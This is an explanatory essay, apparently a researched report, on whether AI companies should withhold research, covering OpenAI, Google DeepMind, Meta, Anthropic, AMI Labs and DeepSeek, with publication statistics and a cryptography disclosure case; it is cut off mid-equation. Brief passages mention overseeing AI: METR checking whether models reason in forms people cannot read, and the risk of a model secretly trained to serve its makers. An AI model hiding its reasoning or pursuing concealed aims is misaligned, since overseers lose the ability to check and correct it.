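# Should AI companies restrict research publication to protect their competitive advantage?

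## How leading AI companies came to publish less

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) employ many researchers, whose papers have made much of the field's progress public. Those papers can also help competitors. Companies in most industries avoid this by keeping their valuable methods secret, but from about 2012 to 2020, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI described many of their most important methods in papers open to anyone.

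Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, still publish research. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others now withhold much of what they know about how to build those models, citing competition, safety and national security. The dispute over this practice concerns papers, methods and findings. It overlaps with the debate about open weights, which are a trained model's parameters that anyone can download. However, a company can release weights without explaining how it trained the model, or publish details about a model and withhold the weights, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI's paper detailed the model's size, its mix of training data and the computing power used.

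### What a machine-learning paper discloses

A paper about a new model normally describes its architecture, which is the design of the neural network, including its size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It also describes the training data and how it was selected, the compute (the total amount of calculation), and the hardware used. It explains what the model learned to predict during training, in what stages, and with what settings. Many papers also include code.

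These details allow an independent team to replicate the result. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) divides them into seven items that a paper can include: pseudocode, open code, open datasets, the division of the data into training and test sets, hardware, software versions, and experimental setup. Without code or pseudocode, the algorithm is ambiguous. If the data is missing, the team must use time and compute to find a substitute that behaves similarly, and if the settings are missing, it has to search for them. In an earlier test that Coakley and colleagues rely on, replicators succeeded with six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%) and five of the fifteen that shared only data (33%), though these samples are tiny.

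Any detail that saves time for researchers replicating a company's work also helps its rivals. Economists use the term "spillover" for the benefit that others get from a firm's research without paying for it. To prevent spillovers, a firm can treat a method as a trade secret, which is information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

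After a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest with a deep neural network in 2012, corporate labs had reasons to accept the spillovers from publishing. Few people then understood the technique, and nearly all of them were academics, who build their careers on papers. Google soon hired Geoffrey Hinton, who had led the Toronto team, and Facebook set up a research laboratory under another academic, Yann LeCun. A company that forbade publication would have struggled to recruit such people. Fortune (2015) observed that commercial AI work often appeared in research papers even though commercial interests ultimately guided it. In 2017, Google researchers published the best-known result of this period, the Transformer architecture, which underlies nearly all large language models, including those of Google's competitors.

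### OpenAI's changing reasons

OpenAI is the best-documented case of the move toward publishing less, because its founders wrote down their reasons at several stages and a legal fight with one of them, Elon Musk, later made private emails public.

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would not need to make money. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and the organisation would share any patents with the world. But the founders qualified this commitment to openness from the start. In the press release, which Conn (2015) reproduced on launch day in *OpenAI Announced*, they wanted AI to spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The page on OpenAI's own site now has "as possible", without "safely".

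Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, emailed Musk about a blog article that questioned whether AI should be open. According to the email, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces, the article argued that if AI systems improved very suddenly (a "hard takeoff") and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup."

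OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a promise to give the technology away. In the main text of its post, OpenAI left out the parenthesis that came next, which VentureBeat printed in full. In it, Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". The complete sentence complicates the two usual stories about OpenAI. Safety was a reason for secrecy years before the company had a product to protect, so it cannot simply be an excuse invented later. But the early openness was also partly a hiring policy that Sutskever expected to end.

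According to OpenAI, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for compute, and by late 2017 they and Musk had decided to create a for-profit entity. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the mission statements in the non-profit's yearly tax filings and found that the 2018 version dropped a passage about building AI as part of a larger community and wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The mission statement kept the claim to be unconstrained by a need for financial return until the 2024 filing.

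In its Charter, also from 2018, OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The Charter gave no commercial reason for publishing less. OpenAI also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. This was an early form of a distinction now made throughout the debate, between capabilities research, which makes models more capable, and safety research, which finds, measures or reduces the harm they may do.

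The first public test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published a paper describing it but released only a small version of the trained model, saying people might use the full one to produce deceptive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. OpenAI was cautious mainly about the weights, and less so about the training data and code. Readers of the paper still learned the model's size and how it worked.

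People at OpenAI have since disagreed about what the episode meant. In 2025 Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" in its blog post about safety. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the new account tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A year later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to GPT-2 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). According to The Decoder's summary, he considers the worries overblown in hindsight but credits the episode with giving rise to "iterative deployment", the company's practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from their use.

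### The GPT-4 report

In March 2023, OpenAI extended its restrictions from model weights to methods. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included extensive test results and a long discussion of risks, but left out most of what a reader would need to build a similar model.

| Item | What OpenAI disclosed | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A Transformer-style model that accepts images and text | The number of parameters and all further design details |
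| Data | Publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from other companies | The sources, their proportions, and how OpenAI assembled the dataset |
| Compute and hardware | Graphs on a relative scale, with GPT-4's training compute set to 1 | The absolute amount of compute and the hardware |
| Training method | Prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word), then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model | Any further detail of either stage |
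| Code | A framework for testing models, OpenAI Evals | The training code |

The GPT-4 Technical Report's section on predictable scaling describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance before paying for the full training run. OpenAI trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their results. Here C is the training compute, L is the model's final loss (its average error in predicting text, measured on OpenAI's internal code), and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. This was a real scientific finding, but OpenAI gave no values for a, b and c and no absolute figure for C, so outsiders could not repeat the forecast. Competitors still learned that such a forecast was possible, which helped them decide whether to attempt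 one.

OpenAI explained the omissions in one sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models without saying which mattered more. It also promised to share more technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

Sutskever, who as chief scientist was well placed to know OpenAI's reasons, ranked competition above safety in explaining the secrecy around GPT-4. *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* (Vincent, The Verge) reports an interview with him the day after the launch. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he said this would change as models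 became capable of greater harm. *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, Fortune, 2023) reports that he gave the same ranking in a separate interview that week.

Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI's earlier approach had been a mistake: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." This fits poorly with the 2016 email, in which he called openness the right policy for the time being and expected it to end. When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied that it made no sense to "open-source" very powerful AI, which conflated sharing research with releasing models. Someone could accept his answer as a reason to withhold a model's weights and still want to know how many parameters it had.

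Legal risk may have been a third motive. Language models learn from huge collections of text that probably include copyrighted work, and makers of image generators were already facing lawsuits over their training data. When Vincent asked whether this was why OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, Sutskever said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the parameter count. He did not respond when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

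### Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, held back most of its capabilities research from early on. Google had far more to change, since it had published more than any other company. Its existing publication review, an internal check on whether, when and in what form researchers may publish, had become notorious in 2020 because of a dispute over a paper co-written by the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru.

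In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made its review of research papers much stricter. Their sources were seven unnamed current and former research scientists. Papers on generative AI that the company classed as "strategic" now had to be held for six months after they were finished before they could be published. Researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper should be published at all. Former employees said the company was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made its Gemini models look bad.

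The report also described two blocked papers. One showed Gemini to be less capable or less safe than rival models, particularly GPT-4. The other exposed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and managers feared that publishing it would look like a hostile act. Neither paper would have revealed a training method to competitors, so the usual trade-secret argument does not apply. But these claims came from a single current employee, so they are weaker evidence than the account of the embargo and approvals. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities and said it routinely published such work after giving the affected company time to fix the flaw. Google DeepMind said its policy changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

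Meta (called Facebook until 2021) had been the large company most identified with openness. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had added a layer of review before researchers at FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, could publish their work. This change is less well established than the one at Google because it rests on one outlet's report, which Meta denied.

### Whether the retreat shows in the numbers

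If frontier labs are withholding research, they should be publishing fewer papers. Counting papers is a rough test because it ignores what each one contains. The GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 report each count as one, although the GPT-4 report discloses less about its model. Several groups have still tried to measure the trend.

In the largest study, published in June 2026, Coakley and colleagues used a language model to read all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They checked its judgements against papers that people had annotated by hand. The share of empirical papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell notably. Coakley and colleagues say the number of industry papers declined, but the chart they cite shows a percentage. Total output at these conferences grew tenfold over the decade, from 1,206 papers to 12,026,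 so a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer industry papers.

The papers that were published did become more open, and the share providing both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Academic papers were better documented until 2017, but industry papers were more often ahead from 2018. Over the whole period, industry led in 200 of 378 comparisons and academia in 177, a difference that chance could explain. The improvement does not show that companies have become more open. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the industry papers still appearing may be essentially academic work, or may describe work that no longer gives the company an edge. A company that stopped submitting its valuable results would produce the same pattern of fewer but better-documented papers.

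The study's design also limits what it can show about frontier labs. It classifies a paper by nine professors and one Google engineer as industry-affiliated, and does the same for a paper from a company that has never trained a large model. Its data end in 2024, before the newspaper reports about Google and Meta.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) measured industry involvement by funding rather than authorship, searching the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences for corporate funders. The industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are a lower bound, since company researchers may not list their own employer as a funder. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences. A more serious limitation here is that the data end before GPT-4, so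 they can show that a modest decline began early but not the effect of anything companies decided in 2023 or later. Gnewuch and Ruas also caution that companies may have moved their research to their own websites and other outlets without making less of it public.

A third count, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), partly addresses that objection. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues combined records from OpenAlex, an open research database, with material taken directly from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic, and divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. On this measure, Google DeepMind produced 969 papers, Microsoft 369, Meta 64, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. The paper reports "some evidence of a broad-based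 decline" between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind.

This is the closest match between the numbers and the reported changes in policy, since it concerns the right company at about the right time, but the cause remains unclear. Strauss and colleagues mention competitive secrecy, citing the Financial Times, but they also point out that Google DeepMind had gone from being a pure research laboratory to developing a product, Gemini. Researchers working on a product write fewer papers even if nobody forbids them to. The data are also incomplete. The team did not collect papers from Meta's website, and its dataset lacks the full version of one of OpenAI's most influential papers, the 2022 work on training models to follow instructions, which has some 13,000 citations.

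Counts of journal and conference papers miss blog posts and technical reports, where some AI companies publish much of their research. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in the OpenAlex database, yet the ones they collected from the company's website had more than 8,000 citations between them. A low count of conference papers is therefore better evidence that a company avoids conferences than that it withholds its findings. However, work posted on a company's website doesn't have to pass outside review before it appears.

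## The case for withholding research

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving details out of its GPT-4 report. These are separate arguments, and people now add national security as a third. A reason for withholding one paper may not apply to the next. For example, a training method may be very valuable and endanger nobody, while a way to break a common encryption scheme may be dangerous but have no use in any product.

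### Commercial return

A company that funds research expects to recover the cost through better products. If it publishes the results, rivals can use them in their own products and reduce the company's return. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) models this trade-off and tests it on 35 years of American data.

Their model has two competing firms, and only one of them does research. The research makes that firm's own innovation cheaper, but the rival learns from it too. The firm chooses its amount of research, r, to maximise its value:

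v = Π(d₀, d₁) − φ(r; λ)d₀ − γr

Here Π is the firm's profit from its products before the costs of innovation and research, d₀ is the amount it innovates, and d₁ is the amount its rival innovates. Each unit of the firm's innovation costs φ, and each unit of research costs γ. The parameter λ is the firm's ability to use its own findings. The rival's ability to use them, θ, affects v through d₁. The firm has done the right amount of research when

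(∂Π/∂d₁)(∂d₁/∂r) − d₀(∂φ/∂r) − γ = 0

The product (∂Π/∂d₁)(∂d₁/∂r), which is normally negative, is the profit the firm loses because its research helps the rival innovate. The term −d₀(∂φ/∂r) is the firm's saving on its own innovation, which is positive because φ falls as research increases. The firm therefore does research until the saving from a little more only just covers its price plus the profit lost by helping the rival. In this model, a rival that learns more easily always makes the firm less valuable. It usually also makes the firm do less research, but there can be exceptions when each firm adjusts its plans to the other's.

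Arora and colleagues found that listed American manufacturers published less when rivals' patents had cited their earlier papers, and more when their own patents had. The researchers matched about 800,000 of the firms' scientific papers, published between 1980 and 2015, with the patents that cited them. They counted citations in a firm's own patents as internal use and those in other firms' patents as spillovers, which they weighted by how closely the two firms competed. In the analysis that used tax credits to isolate changes in rivals' patenting, one more rival citation went with about 0.21 fewer papers a year, and one more internal citation with about 0.33 more. *The risk of research* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that the two kinds of citation were equally common in 1990, but that rival citations were twice as likely by 2015.

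It seems difficult for a firm to publish only the findings that rivals don't want, because rivals tend to use the same research that the firm uses itself. Papers cited by a firm's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other firms' patents, compared with 0.1 for the firm's other papers.

Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that spillovers cause firms to publish less. Because they use papers to measure how much research firms do, their results concern firms that do less research and provide little evidence about firms that finish research and hide it. The most persuasive commercial argument is therefore that a company that must share whatever it discovers may discover less, and that letting it keep some findings secret could keep the research funded.

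The usual example of published research that helped a competitor is Google's 2017 Transformer paper. Google used the architecture, notably in BERT, a language model it added to its search engine in 2019. But OpenAI also built its GPT models on it, and Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* recounts how the launch of ChatGPT surprised Google and led it to declare a "code red". A Google DeepMind researcher later told the Financial Times that releasing such a paper today would be unthinkable.

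Patents are meant to solve this problem by letting an inventor publish and still charge for use. Google patented some aspects of the Transformer, but nobody paid Google for it, according to Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta. He calls the Transformer paper a classic cautionary tale in 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). In the same article, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas says that drug companies can patent what they publish, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosure. This is probably partly because a drug company has to sell the patented molecule openly, while a neural network runs inside a competitor's data centre, where infringement is hard to prove. Large technology companies also hold many patents of their own, so one that sues another can expect a countersuit.

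Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the commercial case in a January 2023 interview with Time magazine. He complained of "freeloaders", including nation states, who read published research without contributing any. Other statements by Google's leaders are second-hand. According to two people who spoke to the Washington Post, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff in February 2023 that they could share papers only after the work had gone into products. Hassabis also reportedly said that DeepMind is "a company, not a university campus" and that anyone who wants a campus is free to leave. CSPaper's *What DeepMind's 6-Month Paper Embargo Tells Us About Big Tech's AI Future* prints this as a direct quotation without giving an occasion, but it comes from an unnamed employee who told the Financial Times what Hassabis says to staff.

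Google also built on research that others had published, which weakens the complaint about freeloaders. The Transformer uses residual connections, a technique for training very deep networks that Microsoft researchers published in 2015, and it extends an attention mechanism that came largely from the University of Montreal. Arora and colleagues found the same dependence across industries, where a firm's market value tended to rise with the number of papers its rivals published and fall with the number of patents those rivals held. Many of the companies that use a firm's research also don't compete closely with it. In an average year, a firm with cited papers received 8.6 citations from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after weighting for competition. Some readers even help the firm, and *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) examines the benefits that companies get when public researchers build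 on corporate science. Each company may still do best by withholding its research while the others publish, but if they all withhold, they all lose a free source of ideas.

### Safety

The safety argument would apply even to an organisation with nothing to sell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out its main mechanism in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If the leading developer of advanced AI is a year ahead of the next one, it can spend up to a year making its system safe and still finish first. If it publishes its methods, the others catch up, and any developer that stops to take precautions loses the race. Bostrom therefore worried about openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities. He did not recommend secrecy in general. He thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, and that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly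 good in the long term too.

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studied how to keep very capable AI under control, announced that it would keep its results internal by default. It would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI feared that a better understanding of how to align AI could also help people build more powerful AI. It had no product to protect, so its policy is good evidence that people can sincerely support withholding research for safety reasons.

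Safety and commercial motives are harder to separate at Anthropic. In its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It does publish much of its safety research, including work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. This policy follows Bostrom's reasoning closely, but it also keeps Anthropic's most valuable methods from competitors, so a company that cared only about money could adopt it too.

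In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, published six recommendations for deciding what is too risky to publish. It asked researchers to disclose more in their papers about possible harms, and to make discussing those harms normal. It asked research managers to review possible consequences earlier in a project and to praise staff who identify problems. It asked conferences and journals to consider these consequences in peer review, and to set up a separate process for risky papers. All six recommendations concern harm to other people, and none gives a company grounds to withhold a paper because it would help a competitor.

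These norms can justify withholding a finding that would help someone cause serious harm, but not one that is merely profitable. For example, the paper on Gemini's weaknesses that Google DeepMind reportedly blocked would have helped the public judge a product without giving anyone a dangerous method.

Bostrom's argument about races is harder to limit, because almost any valuable capabilities result could speed up a competitor. But a company that relies on this argument must also apply it to itself. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whom 许 also quotes, points out that secret research, like published research, may hasten the arrival of dangerous models. A lab that hides a better training method and then uses it to release a stronger model still puts pressure on its rivals. The lab can reply that a careful leader will use its lead to make AI safer,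 but secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to check that it does.

Some people who take the risks of advanced AI very seriously have concluded that research should be far more open. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, released *Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI jointly. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls research transparency the plan's "beating heart". As she describes it, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or architecture designs, and anyone could run any experiment that a company's own researchers could run. Model weights and customer data would remain protected. If a country disliked what it saw, the parties would discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban.

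Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and her argument draws on its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. To get information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, METR had to show in advance how each question was relevant to the risk of losing control of AI. It could ask whether a company's models used architectures that reason in a form people cannot read, and all four said theirs did not. It could not ask them to "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months only a small group within METR could discuss all of the evidence. When the group could finally talk to more people, those people raised considerations it had missed.

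Cotra argues that with full transparency, outside scientists wouldn't need to know in advance which facts matter, and researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and the incentive, could spot violations as they happened. It would also be much harder to secretly train a model to serve its makers' interests.

She acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would surrender much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a more limited arrangement that relies on outside auditors. *Plan A* is also consistent with much of Bostrom's reasoning. In his scenario, secrecy preserves the time that a leader needs for safety, whereas in *Plan A* an international agreement provides that time and transparency lets each side verify that the other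 is complying. A single company that published everything today, without such an agreement, would get little of this benefit and would still help its competitors.

### National security

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for treating AI research as a national secret. He estimated that better algorithms were contributing about as much to AI progress as larger computers were, and that each multiplied effective compute roughly threefold every year. At that rate, four years of algorithmic improvements have about the same effect as using a hundred times as much hardware. The United States can restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but methods don't have to be shipped, and a Chinese lab that obtains them can get more from the chips it already has. Aschenbrenner thought that the labs' security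 was far too weak to stop Chinese spies, and that the most important methods of the next few years would leak unless it improved.

His argument is mainly about theft, and companies would need better security whether or not they published other work. If he is right that the secrets leak, a company that stops publishing without improving its security keeps them from academics, allied countries and independent safety researchers, while the Chinese state can still steal them. Withholding research helps only if it stays secret, and Chinese labs' record of catching up gives some reason to doubt that it will.

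Cryptography provided a more concrete case. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using one of its models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published results on lattice-based cryptography that also posed no practical threat to deployed systems.

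In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. They had reported their findings to the government and restricted access to them, and they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

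The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, wanted AI companies to pause some research, not just keep their methods secret. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress and could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. The government asked for the pause partly because it feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied, but a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed sources who say that all three did. The same sources say that the agency is considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic research, and a right to see significant findings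 first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Security clearances have rarely restricted theoretical science, and American attempts to control encryption software in the 1990s failed.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Turing Award winner, had replied to the idea of a slowdown the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but she objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that new mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she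 co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her point about containment.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement to argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. They did not mention a pause. In a podcast interview released the next day, Sam Altman took a position closer to the NSA's, saying that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

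None of them called for immediate publication of the methods, and the case for withholding them is unusually good. The possible harm is specific, and defenders can act on a warning without seeing the attack because replacement standards already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, and the reason for secrecy will weaken as others do the same. Aschenbrenner's argument for keeping training methods from China has no such end point, because no security update can protect against a more efficient way to train a model.

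## The case for publishing research

### Benefits to the company

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, disputes the commercial argument for secrecy. He thinks a company gains more than it loses when its rivals can read its papers. He has argued for years that open research moves faster because outsiders find mistakes and build on what they read. He also says that the best scientists avoid employers who forbid them to publish. In June 2026 he spoke of a research culture "behind an event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing escapes.

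LeCun can now test this at his own company, AMI Labs, which builds world models. These models learn how an environment changes so that a machine can plan its actions. On its website, AMI promises to work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source". *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) describes the company's plan to publish research and contribute open-source tools while selling licences for its products.

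AMI has begun to keep the promise. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a world model that plans in stages. Its top level makes a coarse long-range plan and passes intermediate goals to the levels below. In a simulated maze, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and needed less computation for planning. The team also reported a failure on a block-pushing task and released its code. All five authors list AMI as an affiliation. Later that month, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) published *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, also with code.

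AMI's publishing record is still short. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) notes that most earlier papers by AMI's staff had ties to their previous employers. It also counts a third October paper, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), as AMI's work, but that research came from Meta. Several of AMI's authors hold university posts or are still students, so they would want to publish anyway.

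AMI is more secretive about its business. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, a co-founder, refused to discuss products or a timetable, and that a company supplying data to this market did not know what its customers were building. This is consistent with AMI's promise, which covers research. Kitson's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that AMI raised about €1 billion in 2026. But AMI has yet to sell anything that a competitor could copy from its papers, and its promise will be harder to keep once it does.

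*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, provides better evidence for LeCun's claim about recruitment. Stern surveyed biologists seeking jobs after postdoctoral research. The strongest candidates tend to get both high pay and the freedom to publish, so comparing different people would hide any trade-off between the two. Stern therefore compared the offers each person had received. Employers who let their scientists publish offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay, which suggests that scientists will give up income to publish.

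Stern's sample was small, and biologists in the 1990s earned far less than AI researchers do today. If his result applies to AI, a secretive lab has to pay its researchers more. The extra expense may matter to a start-up, but a frontier lab that spends billions on compute can easily afford it. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to hire excellent researchers while withholding most of their methods.

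Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, argued that publishing helped the company recruit and did little harm to its competitive position. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing quickly, and that it had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and their accumulated experience, which a rival could not get from a paper. Engineers, he said, took pride in seeing others follow their work. He also wanted China to contribute to the technology after years of benefiting from other countries' research, which partly answers Demis Hassabis's complaint about freeloaders.

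DeepSeek could take this view more easily than most companies. Liang's hedge fund paid for its research, so it had less need to earn the money back from customers. It was also behind the American leaders at the time, and a company that is catching up has fewer secrets to lose. A leader loses more by publishing a method if its rivals would otherwise have taken a long time to find it.

### Benefits to the field

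What companies withhold matters more because universities cannot do the same research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, reports that about 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% did in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when the average industry model had 29 times as many parameters as the average academic one. The share of papers at leading conferences with an industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

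Ahmed and his co-authors worried that the public would lack alternatives to commercial AI, and that academics would struggle even to study the leading models. Their figures also strengthen the case for publishing, because no university can repeat an experiment that costs tens of millions of dollars. If a company withholds what it found, others will learn it only if another rich company makes the same finding and publishes it.

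Companies can narrow AI research even when they publish. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Joel Klinger and two colleagues, 2020) found that the variety of topics in AI papers had stopped growing, and that companies worked on a narrower range than universities, mostly on deep learning. Companies' papers were also more influential, so their choices affected what others studied. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) found a similar pattern in about 9,250 papers from a website that links papers to their code. Purely academic teams still wrote most of them, but mixed university and company teams tended to choose the kinds of questions companies do, and their papers and code were more successful.

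These studies give less clear support for publishing than they first seem to. The range of research topics narrowed while companies were publishing freely, partly because academics followed what they published. More papers from the same companies would give universities better information about current methods, but would probably not broaden the range of topics. Public funding for compute would address the narrowing more directly.

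There is also evidence that corporate involvement improves research. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) found that papers at top AI conferences averaged 115 citations with corporate involvement and 38 without. Most of this gap arises because companies hire researchers whose work would be highly cited anywhere. To control for this, Yue studied 3,965 researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and compared the papers each researcher wrote with their university team and their company team. The company papers received between 12% and 44% more citations, depending on the method. Corporate involvement also made a paper 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%.

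Yue attributes the benefit to companies' resources, such as computing power, private data and engineers. The benefit was larger at firms with more research activity. Companies steered these researchers towards commercially useful subjects, including language processing, and away from combining AI with medicine, biochemistry or physics, but on average the resources outweighed these constraints.

The comparison is a good one, though it cannot rule out that people take their most promising ideas to the team with more computers. Citations may also reflect a company's fame. The study is more relevant to publication because it includes only papers that companies allowed to appear, so it shows that corporate research can be very useful to other scientists once they can read it. A company that does equally good work but keeps it secret provides none of this benefit, at least until others rediscover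 the work or gain from its products.

### Checking what companies claim

Publication also lets other people check whether a result is true. In a May 2024 argument with Elon Musk, which Houssard quotes, LeCun wrote that research must be "correct and reproducible" to count as science, and that this requires publishing it in enough detail.

Suppose a company announces a new training method and reports that its model scores ten points higher on a test of reasoning. The method may have caused the improvement, but so may extra compute or better data. The training data may also have included the test questions. A researcher who has the method, the data and enough compute can train two models that differ only in the method and compare them. If the company withholds the method, other researchers cannot make this comparison. If it withholds only the data, a second team that gets a lower score cannot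 tell whether the original claim was wrong or its own data was worse. The team also cannot search the original data for the test questions.

Outsiders can still test a finished model through the company's website or programming interface. These tests can show that the model does well on new questions, but rarely why. The company may also change or withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the tests.

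Full disclosure lets other laboratories check research results. OpenAI fitted a curve for GPT-4 that predicts how a model's error falls as training compute increases, and in RoboJEPA, Zholus and colleagues did the same for models that control robots. They trained on 23 public datasets, several of them from Google, and released the training code and every trained model, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Another laboratory can measure the errors again and fit its own curve without paying to train the models, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-4.

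The second AMI paper received outside scrutiny within weeks. Balestriero and LeCun wanted to prove that models trained separately on different kinds of data, such as images and text, can learn essentially the same representation of the world. In their mathematical model, the world has a finite number of states, and a model assigns each state z a list of k numbers, h(z). Training uses pairs of observations and minimises

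E‖h(z) − h(z′)‖²

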